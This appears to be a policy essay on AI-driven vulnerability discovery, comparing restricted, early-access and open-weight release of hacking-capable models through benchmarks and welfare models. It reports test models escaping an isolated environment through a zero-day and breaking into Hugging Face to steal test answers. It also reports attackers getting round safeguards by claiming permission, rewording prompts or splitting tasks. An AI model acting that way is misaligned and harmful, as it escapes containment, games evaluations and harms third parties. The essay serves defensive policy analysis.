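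Cheaper experiments also show large gains from better harnesses. In *ChainAgent* (2026), a specialised harness found 136 vulnerabilities in web applications using DeepSeek-v4-Flash, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, found 58 with the same model. ChainAgent also looks for ways to combine flaws into an attack. Codex did badly at this even with the stronger GPT-5.4.

But a better harness can't always make up for a weaker model. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tested models on long security tasks in software that included the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The open-weight models completed too few tasks to usefully compare their effort with that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. That was in May, three months before GLM-5.3, so the gap has probably narrowed.

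Niels Provos, a security researcher, came closest to what an ordinary defender might do. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes a workflow built on IronCurtain, his open-source harness. One agent directs the investigation using a shared journal, without reading any of the program's code, and sends other agents to form a theory, build a test and run it. With Anthropic's publicly available models and some manual help, Provos reproduced the discovery of the OpenBSD flaw, whose faulty code he had added himself in 1998. He then ran the same workflow on a widely used library with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and found a previously unreported flaw that was 18 years old.

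An investigation cost roughly $30 to $150, depending on the model, which a small project could afford. But Provos still partly depended on providers. He ran GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers because a smaller model that might have fitted on a workstation couldn't operate the workflow. He also used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the flaw was, because he considered it better at deep analysis.

Harnesses can also lose a real vulnerability without alerting the user. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes 13 ways this can happen across 12 harnesses. Its authors, who maintain two of the harnesses, hid a single flaw from several of them at once. Public code lets maintainers find and fix these failures. It could also help a malicious contributor to a project like Parcel work out where to put a flaw so that the volunteers' scanner won't report it.

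### curl and the AI Cyber Challenge

The best real-world comparison of AI tools for finding flaws comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Many groups search the same code with AI, and curl's maintainers judge every report, so a company can't inflate its score by counting false alarms as real flaws.

In May 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that a scan with Mythos Preview had found one vulnerability. Other researchers then joined the search, and curl's June release fixed 18. Aisle had found six of these, according to its *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl* (2026). The AI company with the next most had found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found one each. By autumn, Aisle had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person ever had, Stenberg wrote in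 posts collected with *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

Aisle's lead is smaller if severity counts. SecurityWeek reported that four of June's 18 vulnerabilities were medium severity and the rest low. In September an Anthropic researcher using OSS-Scanner, the company's free service for open-source projects, reported a much worse one that could let a malicious server run commands on a computer that was uploading a file. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely but rated the vulnerability high severity, a level that only two other curl vulnerabilities had reached since 2021, both too early to be Aisle's.

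OSS-Scanner was less impressive in November, when it sent curl 45 more reports. The maintainers confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So neither Anthropic, which developed the restricted model, nor its rival Aisle was clearly better. Aisle found many more flaws, but Anthropic found the one that worried the maintainers most, and nobody has published how much time or money each spent.

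Aisle's results are better evidence that defenders don't have to depend on Mythos than that open tools are enough. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the company combines proprietary models with open-source models that it has trained further on its own security knowledge. Aisle's harness is a commercial product, and Stenberg credits the company's skilled staff as well as its software, so Parcel's volunteers can't get the same capability by downloading open tools.

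Fort thinks defenders can often do without exploits, and he doesn't claim to match Mythos at writing them. He compares vulnerabilities to loose bricks in a castle wall. A defender who cements them all doesn't need to know which five an attacker would pull out. Provos disagrees in part, because he considers a working demonstration essential. Without one, he argues, a security team wastes time on false alarms, and he needed to investigate exploitation to show that his 18-year-old flaw was serious. If he is right, matching Mythos at finding flaws isn't quite enough for defence.

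Defenders can use the free systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In the final round, which ended in August 2025, they found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real ones. The average task cost about $152.

The finalists released their systems as open source, which gave everyone the harnesses, but the teams had relied heavily on hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A volunteer who wants to avoid those companies has to connect an open-weight model and check how much performance drops. Trail of Bits, whose system came second, has since joined OpenAI in Patch the Planet, so even a company with its own good open system evidently sees a use for human experts and a hosted model.

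### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used its own AI monitoring to detect an AI agent that had broken into the company's systems. The agent had used a malicious dataset to get in, then stolen credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

The security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agent had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

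Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym, with refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models found a zero-day in a program that fetched software packages, used it to get online, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, and broke in to take them.

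One of those models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Although outsiders could not apply to use it, Hugging Face still needed defences against it. Keeping a model internal limits who can give it instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within them.

A model also refused to write an exploit when Provos asked it to confirm the severity of the flaw. He divided the job into seven steps, and the model completed two before refusing again. Fortunately, the second step gave him enough evidence. A criminal using a modified open-weight model would have met no refusals.

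Vetting in advance might have solved Hugging Face's problem, and OpenAI added the company to its trusted-access program after the attack. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident. That advice seems right for any organisation that can afford it, because even a two-day wait for Defense Access is too long for someone who discovers the need on a Saturday night. Approval also wouldn't have kept the stolen credentials inside the company. But a small hospital probably doesn't have spare servers that can run GLM 5.2, and would need someone else to host it.

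### Removable safeguards and unskilled attackers

Criminals can use open-weight models too, often with little effort. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. Expert attackers might have found another model anyway, so a release may most help people who could never have built an exploit themselves.

Commey compares how much an open release adds for attackers and for defenders. Suppose a model is worth *q* to a group that obtains substitutes at a rate λ. By time *t*, the group has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*). An open release helps the group only if it has no substitute, so on average the release adds *q*e^(−λ*t*). Commey assumes rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders. After one year, release adds 39% of the model's full value for those attackers and 50% for the defenders.

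This favors openness, but the same calculation for unskilled attackers counts against it. They have almost no other way to get such a model, so λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly 100% of the model's value. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but the result holds whenever unskilled attackers have the fewest alternatives. Enough harm from them can outweigh everything the defenders gain.

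Uren replies that hosted models already help unskilled attackers. He cites a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models he had permission and gave them vague instructions, and they researched targets, wrote exploit code and collected data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and carried on.

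Safeguards on hosted models failed badly in this case, but removing them could still do more harm. After such a failure, developers can improve the safeguards and close the attacker's account. Fable's filters, for example, now block exploit-writing regardless of what permission the user claims to have. Developers can't fix safeguards this way on model weights that someone else has downloaded. Uren noted in June that open-weight models couldn't yet run a whole attack campaign for a user who merely asked, but GLM-5.3 has since made that less reassuring.

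Provos says people had the same debate each time researchers released a powerful security tool, such as the attack toolkit Metasploit or the network scanner nmap, and defenders ended up with the tool. The comparison with AI models is fair for skilled users. But someone who downloaded Metasploit still had to learn how to attack a network, whereas the models in Uren's example supplied much of that knowledge.

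R Street argues that equal access favors defenders. A bank and a thief may have the same model, but only the bank can use it on the bank's private source code, and once the bank patches a flaw, the thief can't exploit it. This advantage is real for code the bank wrote and can fix, but smaller for products it bought. Keeping source code private offers limited protection. According to OpenAI, its models found new ways into real systems during the Hugging Face attack without seeing those systems' source code.

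Baloo accepts that open-weight models are insurance for defenders but also help attackers. She tells heads of security to assume that attackers have capable models, and to invest in faster detection and repair. That is sound advice for a hospital, which can't stop attackers from using GLM-5.3 and might as well use it too. A developer deciding whether to publish a stronger model faces a different choice, because unskilled attackers don't have that model yet.

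## The case for early access followed by wide release

Supporters of early access would give the model to selected defenders first, let them find and patch flaws for a limited time, and then release it to everyone. Like those who favor restriction, they think defenders need a head start. But they also expect attackers to obtain something equally capable before long, and they don't want Parcel's volunteers to wait indefinitely for access.

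The idea predates AI models that can hack. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, a model that wrote text, so it released smaller versions first and the largest 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. It was never clear what people should do with that delay, because they couldn't install a patch against machine-written text. When a model can find software flaws, companies can use the delay to fix their software. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggested that AI developers agree on a standard 90-day window in which major software makers could use new tools to search their own systems for flaws, much as coordinated disclosure gives them time to write a patch.

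*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also proposed releasing offensive abilities in stages. Developers would keep the strongest attacking agents in audited, isolated environments and use them to train purely defensive agents, which they could then release safely. This plan is closer to restriction, however, because the public would get a different model from the one that found the flaws.

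### A date or a condition

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access, but Anthropic never set an end date for it. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote that a general release of equally capable models would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later, which left little time to adjust for anyone who had planned around that statement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* quotes Anthropic's announcement that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

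Fable 5 also left the main restriction in place, because its filters block exploit-writing. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic had no clear timeline for offering it to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

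A restriction like this ends when the developer judges its safeguards good enough, which could take days or years. Under the early-access plan, the developer says in advance when everyone else will get the model, so the chosen defenders know how long they have to find and fix flaws.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 came closer to this approach. In late June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to start with a small group. Quartz (2026) reported that the group had 20 partners, each approved by the government. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) confirmed that it came on July 9. OpenAI objected to making such previews the long-term default, partly because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders. Two weeks may be enough for officials to test a model, but it is very little time for a hospital to install patches. The general version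 had filters, so even after July 9 most people couldn't use GPT-5.6 for advanced attacks.

Governments can add a review before early access begins. A US executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme that gives officials up to 30 days to examine a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Another law firm's guide, Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, notes that the partners get access only after the government does, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. The partners also lose time, because attackers can keep looking for a substitute while only officials have the model.

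OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period before strong hacking abilities become widely available. No developer controls when that period ends. If attackers catch up in March, an early-access program that runs until June gives its members no advantage over them from then on.

### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

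Landolt and colleagues tried to work out how long a head start should last by adding a third player, an AI laboratory, to their race between attacker and defender. The laboratory moves first and chooses a window of *W* week-long rounds. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker has to use the previous generation until the window ends. If *W* is zero, both get the new model at once. The laboratory can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous generation for all 48 rounds.

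The other two players then race through the steps of attack and repair. Five rates describe what an AI model can do at those steps. Each is the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds within a week:

| Step | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover the vulnerability (both sides) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
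| Write a patch | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| *Average weeks until the attacker has an exploit* | 39 | 12 | 7 |
| *Average weeks until the defender ships a patch* | 35 | 13 | 10 |

Nobody has measured these rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues estimated them with a panel made up of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in five roles: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The model received the same evidence in each role, including benchmark results for attack and repair, data on how soon exploits follow patches, and developers' reports on their own models. The table gives the panel's averages for three of the five AI models it rated. The last two rows are calculated from the rates, since a step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average and shipping takes one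 week. These calculations leave out the attacker's option of working from the patch.

On these averages, who has a model matters more than how good the model is. If both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender moves, the defender finishes first, shipping the patch after about ten weeks, while the attacker takes nearly twelve to produce an exploit.

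The attacker pulls ahead in the table because the panel thought newer models had improved more at building exploits than at writing patches. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of building an exploit nearly doubled, while the chance of writing a patch rose by less than a third. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but that can't be the whole explanation, because with GPT-4o's rates the defender has just as many steps and still finishes first. If the panel was wrong about how the newer models had improved, giving everyone the model at once looks less dangerous.

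Landolt and colleagues assume that another 11% of machines install a patch each week after it ships. They base this on the average time software companies take to fix a vulnerability, about 63 days. An attack three weeks after the patch ships therefore does about two thirds of the damage it would have done at first, and an attack after nine weeks does almost none. If at least 45% of machines installed the patch each week, attackers in the game would stop turning patches into exploits.

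In the full game, one unit of welfare equals the damage from a week's attack on completely unpatched machines. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, the defender's loss barely changes, from 13.79 units to 13.22, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.47 and the frequency to 0.26. The laboratory's best early-access window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks with one vulnerability and 24 weeks with two.

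Landolt and colleagues also redrew the rates 150 times for each of four successive model releases, to allow for disagreement within the panel. Some early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest figure for Mythos Preview. That range is probably too narrow, because the panel's five members were all GPT-5.1 and may well share the same mistakes, which redrawing rates around their average wouldn't reveal.

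### What ends the window in the game

A longer window does not harm the defender in this game, because there is only one defender and it has the model from the start. The window ends only because the laboratory loses 0.05 units for each week it withholds the model. Landolt and colleagues had no data for this loss, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the best window was neither zero nor the whole game. At that value, the laboratory loses 1.2 units over a 24-week delay, and the defender loses 3.48 fewer units than under immediate release.

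The game supports giving defenders a head start, but the argument for ending that head start depends on a number the game's designers picked. A large part of that number should be the losses of defenders outside the program, such as a hospital that can't scan its own software for 24 weeks, because the calculation doesn't count those losses anywhere else.

Other simplifications matter less to the choice. In the model, each side can see the other's progress, which favors the defender, since a real bank doesn't know which of its flaws an attacker is working on. The attacker uses no resources to attack, which probably exaggerates the harm. Landolt and colleagues also found that the rates of patch testing and patch writing had the most influence on both attack success and the defender's welfare. A laboratory that wants to help Parcel might therefore achieve as much by building a good patch-testing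 tool as by adding a month to the window.

The case for early access is strongest if attackers cannot steal or download an equally good model, or buy access to a competitor's, before the laboratory releases its own.

### Who finds a substitute first

Commey's welfare model is about those other sources. In the model, early access ends when the developer publishes open weights with safeguards. "Wide release" there therefore goes further than OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which stayed on servers OpenAI controls.

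Under controlled access, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate *s* per year and defenders at a rate *u*. Commey's assumed rates of 0.95 and 0.70 mean average waits of about 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 for the defenders. To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each can expect to spend with a substitute and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate *r*. For a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, the total is

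λ / (*r*(λ + *r*)).

This total rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives skilled attackers more access than defenders exactly when *s* is greater than *u*. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the attackers have a substitute during 73% of the discounted future and the defenders during 67%.

Releasing the model could still do more harm than good, because unskilled attackers could do more damage with it than the extra defenders prevent. The model might also be more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, skilled attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do, but the model is five times as useful to the attackers, so release still adds more to their expected capability after a year than to the defenders'.

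Commey derives a threshold for release from a simplified version in which harm grows in proportion to capability. Suppose first that skilled attackers could never find a substitute. Open release would then probably do worse than control, by some net loss per year. Let θ be that loss divided by the yearly harm skilled attackers would do with the model. Open release is better than control when

*s* > *r*θ / (1 − θ).

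With *r* at 0.35, an illustrative θ of 0.6 gives a threshold of 0.525 a year, so release is better if attackers would need less than about 23 months on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, release is better only if they would need less than four months on average. Once θ reaches 1, control is better however quickly they find one, because unskilled misuse and irreversible losses outweigh everything else. If θ is zero or negative, release is better even when skilled attackers have no substitute.

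In Commey's full model, which has to be solved by computer, a large gap between attackers and defenders is disproportionately harmful. Commey ran the model with one set of baseline values and then with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and repeated the exercise with wider ranges for each input. The table shows the results, where higher welfare is better.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations where it is best | Same, with wider ranges |
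|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Early access, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate open weights, minimal safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Early access performs best at the baseline, but only narrowly. The best early-access period is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. The percentages aren't probabilities, since they depend on which combinations Commey chose to try. Widening the ranges alone raises the figure for controlled access from 18% to 32%.

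Whether controlled access is best depends more on the level of unskilled misuse than on how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of input combinations when unskilled misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. That share falls from 25.3% when skilled attackers' speed in finding substitutes is in the slowest quarter of its range to 12.9% when it is in the fastest. These results suggest that debates about release, which often concentrate on what capable attackers can already get, should give at least as much weight to how many new attackers a release would create.

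### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey also calculates the chance that the chosen defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the planned release. Suppose defenders put protection in place at a rate of *m* per year, attackers find substitutes at rate *s*, and the window lasts *w* years. The chance density of a defender finishing at time *t* is *m*e^(−*mt*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−*st*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance that the defender finishes first:

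*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*w*)).

This example uses Commey's assumed *s* of 0.95, illustrative values of *m*, and an illustrative window of a quarter of a year, about the length that *Asymmetry by Design* suggested. A large software company might need three months on average, which means *m* = 4. Then *m* + *s* is 4.95, the first factor is 0.81, and the second is 0.71, so the company has about a 57% chance of finishing in time. A hospital that needs a year on average has *m* = 1 and factors of 0.51 and 0.39, so its chance is about 20%.

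| Length of window | Defender needing 3 months on average | Defender needing a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 20% |
| 6 months | 74% | 32% |
| 12 months | 80% | 44% |
| No planned end | 81% | 51% |

The fast defender has a better chance with three months than the slow one has with unlimited time. Help with installing patches would benefit the hospital more than a longer window would. Extending the window from six months to twelve barely helps the software company and makes everyone outside the program wait another half year.

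Attackers may also be faster than Commey assumes. An *s* of 0.95 means they need more than a year on average. In another of Commey's examples, attackers need three months and the defender needs two years. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely adds almost nothing.

### What each calculation leaves out

At Commey's assumed rate, with *s* at 0.95, attackers have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute within the 24-week window in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Landolt and colleagues' game does not include substitutes, so the defender keeps its full advantage until the last day. Including them would make a long window less valuable and strengthen the case for releasing earlier.

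Commey includes substitutes but treats the defender's work as one event that happens at a random time. It leaves out patch testing, gradual installation, and attackers who learn about a flaw from the patch itself. These omissions make it easy to choose too high a value for *m*. If a company writes a patch in three weeks and its customers take nine more to install it, the defender's work takes twelve weeks, not three. Commey also leaves out patches that don't work and the possibility that one of the selected defenders leaks the model.

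Neither calculation describes defenders in much detail. Landolt and colleagues model a single defender. Commey at least assumes that an early-access program reaches about half as much of the defensive effort as an open release would, but treats all of that half as working at the same average speed. Real programs are likely to choose large software companies, which are fast. The town councils and clinics that run their products are slow, and programs are likely to leave many of them out.

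### What happened to the firms with a head start

Project Glasswing provides some evidence about early access. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared published vulnerabilities in the products of 13 American firms that had Mythos Preview with those of Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact vulnerabilities, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

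Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed more vulnerabilities, not because attacks declined. For example, if a firm goes from disclosing 1,000 vulnerabilities to disclosing 2,400, and attackers exploit 14 both times, the share falls by 58%.

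The result is still encouraging because every disclosure tells attackers something, and here they apparently made no use of the additional disclosures. The fall was mostly in flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them, which Mosk considers consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did.

The program also changed where independent researchers outside it, who earn money by reporting flaws, looked for them. They had to compete with teams that had Mythos Preview. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Some excluded companies therefore had their products examined more closely, even though they had no access to the model. Parcel's volunteers could benefit in the same way if they have time to deal with the reports.

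Mosk's comparison is limited because Chinese firms disclose flaws under stricter national rules and the records don't show whether users installed the patches. A second comparison, with large firms outside China, ends in May 2026 because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. The study also can't show what happens when a head start ends, since Anthropic still hadn't given everyone an unfiltered Mythos. Its results support giving defenders a model early, but people who want a much longer restriction also favor that.

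### Choosing the end

Commey would end the early-access window when certain work is complete, such as testing patches, protecting systems and supporting organisations that can't manage alone. A fixed date might arrive while half the water companies are still exposed. But the work can run late, and attackers won't wait for it. If someone publishes an equally strong open-weight model while Glasswing's partners are still patching, continued restriction no longer keeps that ability from attackers who can run the new model. Parcel's volunteers may not have the hardware to run it, so they would still be waiting for access. Commey therefore lists new foreign weights among the events that should make a developer reconsider.

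A sensible plan would probably set a deadline for wide release and allow an earlier date if a substitute appears. It would also have to cover the case where the model still looks too dangerous to publish as open weights at the deadline. A hosted release with filters is a safer way to end the early-access period than open weights, because the developer can reverse it.

A developer's own interests can lead it to restrict access for too long or too short a time. Commey notes that restricted access protects subscription revenue, so a developer may find reasons to prolong it. Landolt and colleagues point out that a developer weighs its own losses from delay, so it may choose a window that is wrong for everyone else. If the developer announced the wide-release date in advance, along with the reasons that could change it, outsiders could at least see when it departed from its plan.

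## How long restriction delays attackers

Restricting a model or giving defenders early access to it helps them only until attackers find a substitute. The best measurements of how long that takes come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI paired open-weight models with older closed models that performed about equally well and measured the time between their release dates.

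### The July 2026 comparison

AISI began with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

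GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also from a Chinese company, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each model still matched the same older models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

The open-weight models did worse on simulated networks. AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got no further than Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models for hacking. AISI couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked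 the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan, which a better harness might fix.

AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Two models are weak evidence of a trend. The 4-to-7-month estimate also fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network was evidently longer.

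The open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, were cheaper to run than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but extra attempts won't help if the task includes a step the model can't do.

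As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the simulated networks, so both kinds of model look more dangerous than they would be against a well-run bank. This may not change the lag between them much. AISI also did little to tune the open-weight models, and a determined attacker would probably do more, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from these results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

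### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The next strong open-weight model did not repeat that jump. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights soon afterwards. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. In one test, each model tried to build exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 built none of the most serious kind, which let an attacker run any code they like, while the best American models averaged 20.

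On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, about 100 days before K3's release. K3 was much less reliable, but a criminal with many possible victims can tolerate an attack that fails nine times out of ten. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that K3 sustained long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the harder of two sets of tests.

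By the end of the year, an open-weight model had caught up with the restricted models of early summer, at least at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newer model, whose weights came out in November, with the model Anthropic released to vetted partners in June. AISI tested them on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones.

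The first network, Doing Life, had antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). In a harder version, where the model started outside the network with no login, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21 of 23 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Neither model broke into the third network, Zero Energy.

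Ten attempts are too few to show which of two models this close is better. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The test also left out exploit development, K3's greatest weakness in July. AISI didn't run Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 on these networks, so nobody has shown directly that K3.1 Pro matches them. It probably matches them at this kind of attack, because AISI considers Mythos 5 representative of the best closed models of June, two months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

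| Closed model | Open-weight model that performed about as well | Lag | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 70 narrow tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | 70 narrow tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | The Last Ones |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months | Three newer networks |

The difference in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The cyber test Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, and AISI had expected it to defeat AI models for much longer than it did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's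 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its attempts. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

### From a lag to a delay

An attacker's wait can be shorter than the lag between two models' release dates. Anyone with an account could use Opus 4.6 from the day it came out, so an attacker who could get past its safeguards didn't need to wait four months for GLM-5.2.

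Restricting Mythos delayed some attackers for longer than the table suggests. Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview on April 7. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as a hosted service about six and a half months later, and it took at least another week before anyone could download it. An attacker who needed a model that strong and had no other way to get one had to wait all that time.

Safeguards also affect the comparison. AISI switched them off on Mythos 5, but most attackers can't do the same. They choose between a public model such as Fable, which blocks exploit-writing, and an open-weight model that may be months behind but won't refuse. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify or trick it. The open-weight model may therefore be an attacker's best option, even though it is weaker.

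Attackers also need only a model that is good enough for the job. Commey defines a substitute by the task, so a model could replace Mythos for finding flaws in Parcel but not for breaking into a hospital unaided. Someone using published flaws to attack servers that haven't been updated may not need a new model. Uren thinks ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, and suggests that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers, would do. One version runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to AW Signals' *Issue #5* (2026).

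The strongest open-weight models need far more hardware, which can add to the delay. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. Attackers without such machines can rent them or use Moonshot's service, though Moonshot could see requests sent to its service and close the attackers' accounts.

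Running costs are unlikely to delay anyone for long. K3.1 Pro used about $42 of computing in each successful attack. If failed attempts cost the same, a break-in would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version once they are included. Failed attempts on a real network could also alert its owner, which may matter more to the attacker than the money.

### Other routes to a substitute

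An attacker doesn't have to wait for an open-weight release, and can try several of the routes that Commey lists at once. Each route *j* has its own rate λ*j*, the attacker uses whichever succeeds first, and if the routes are independent their rates add up:

λ = λ1 + λ2 + λ3 + …

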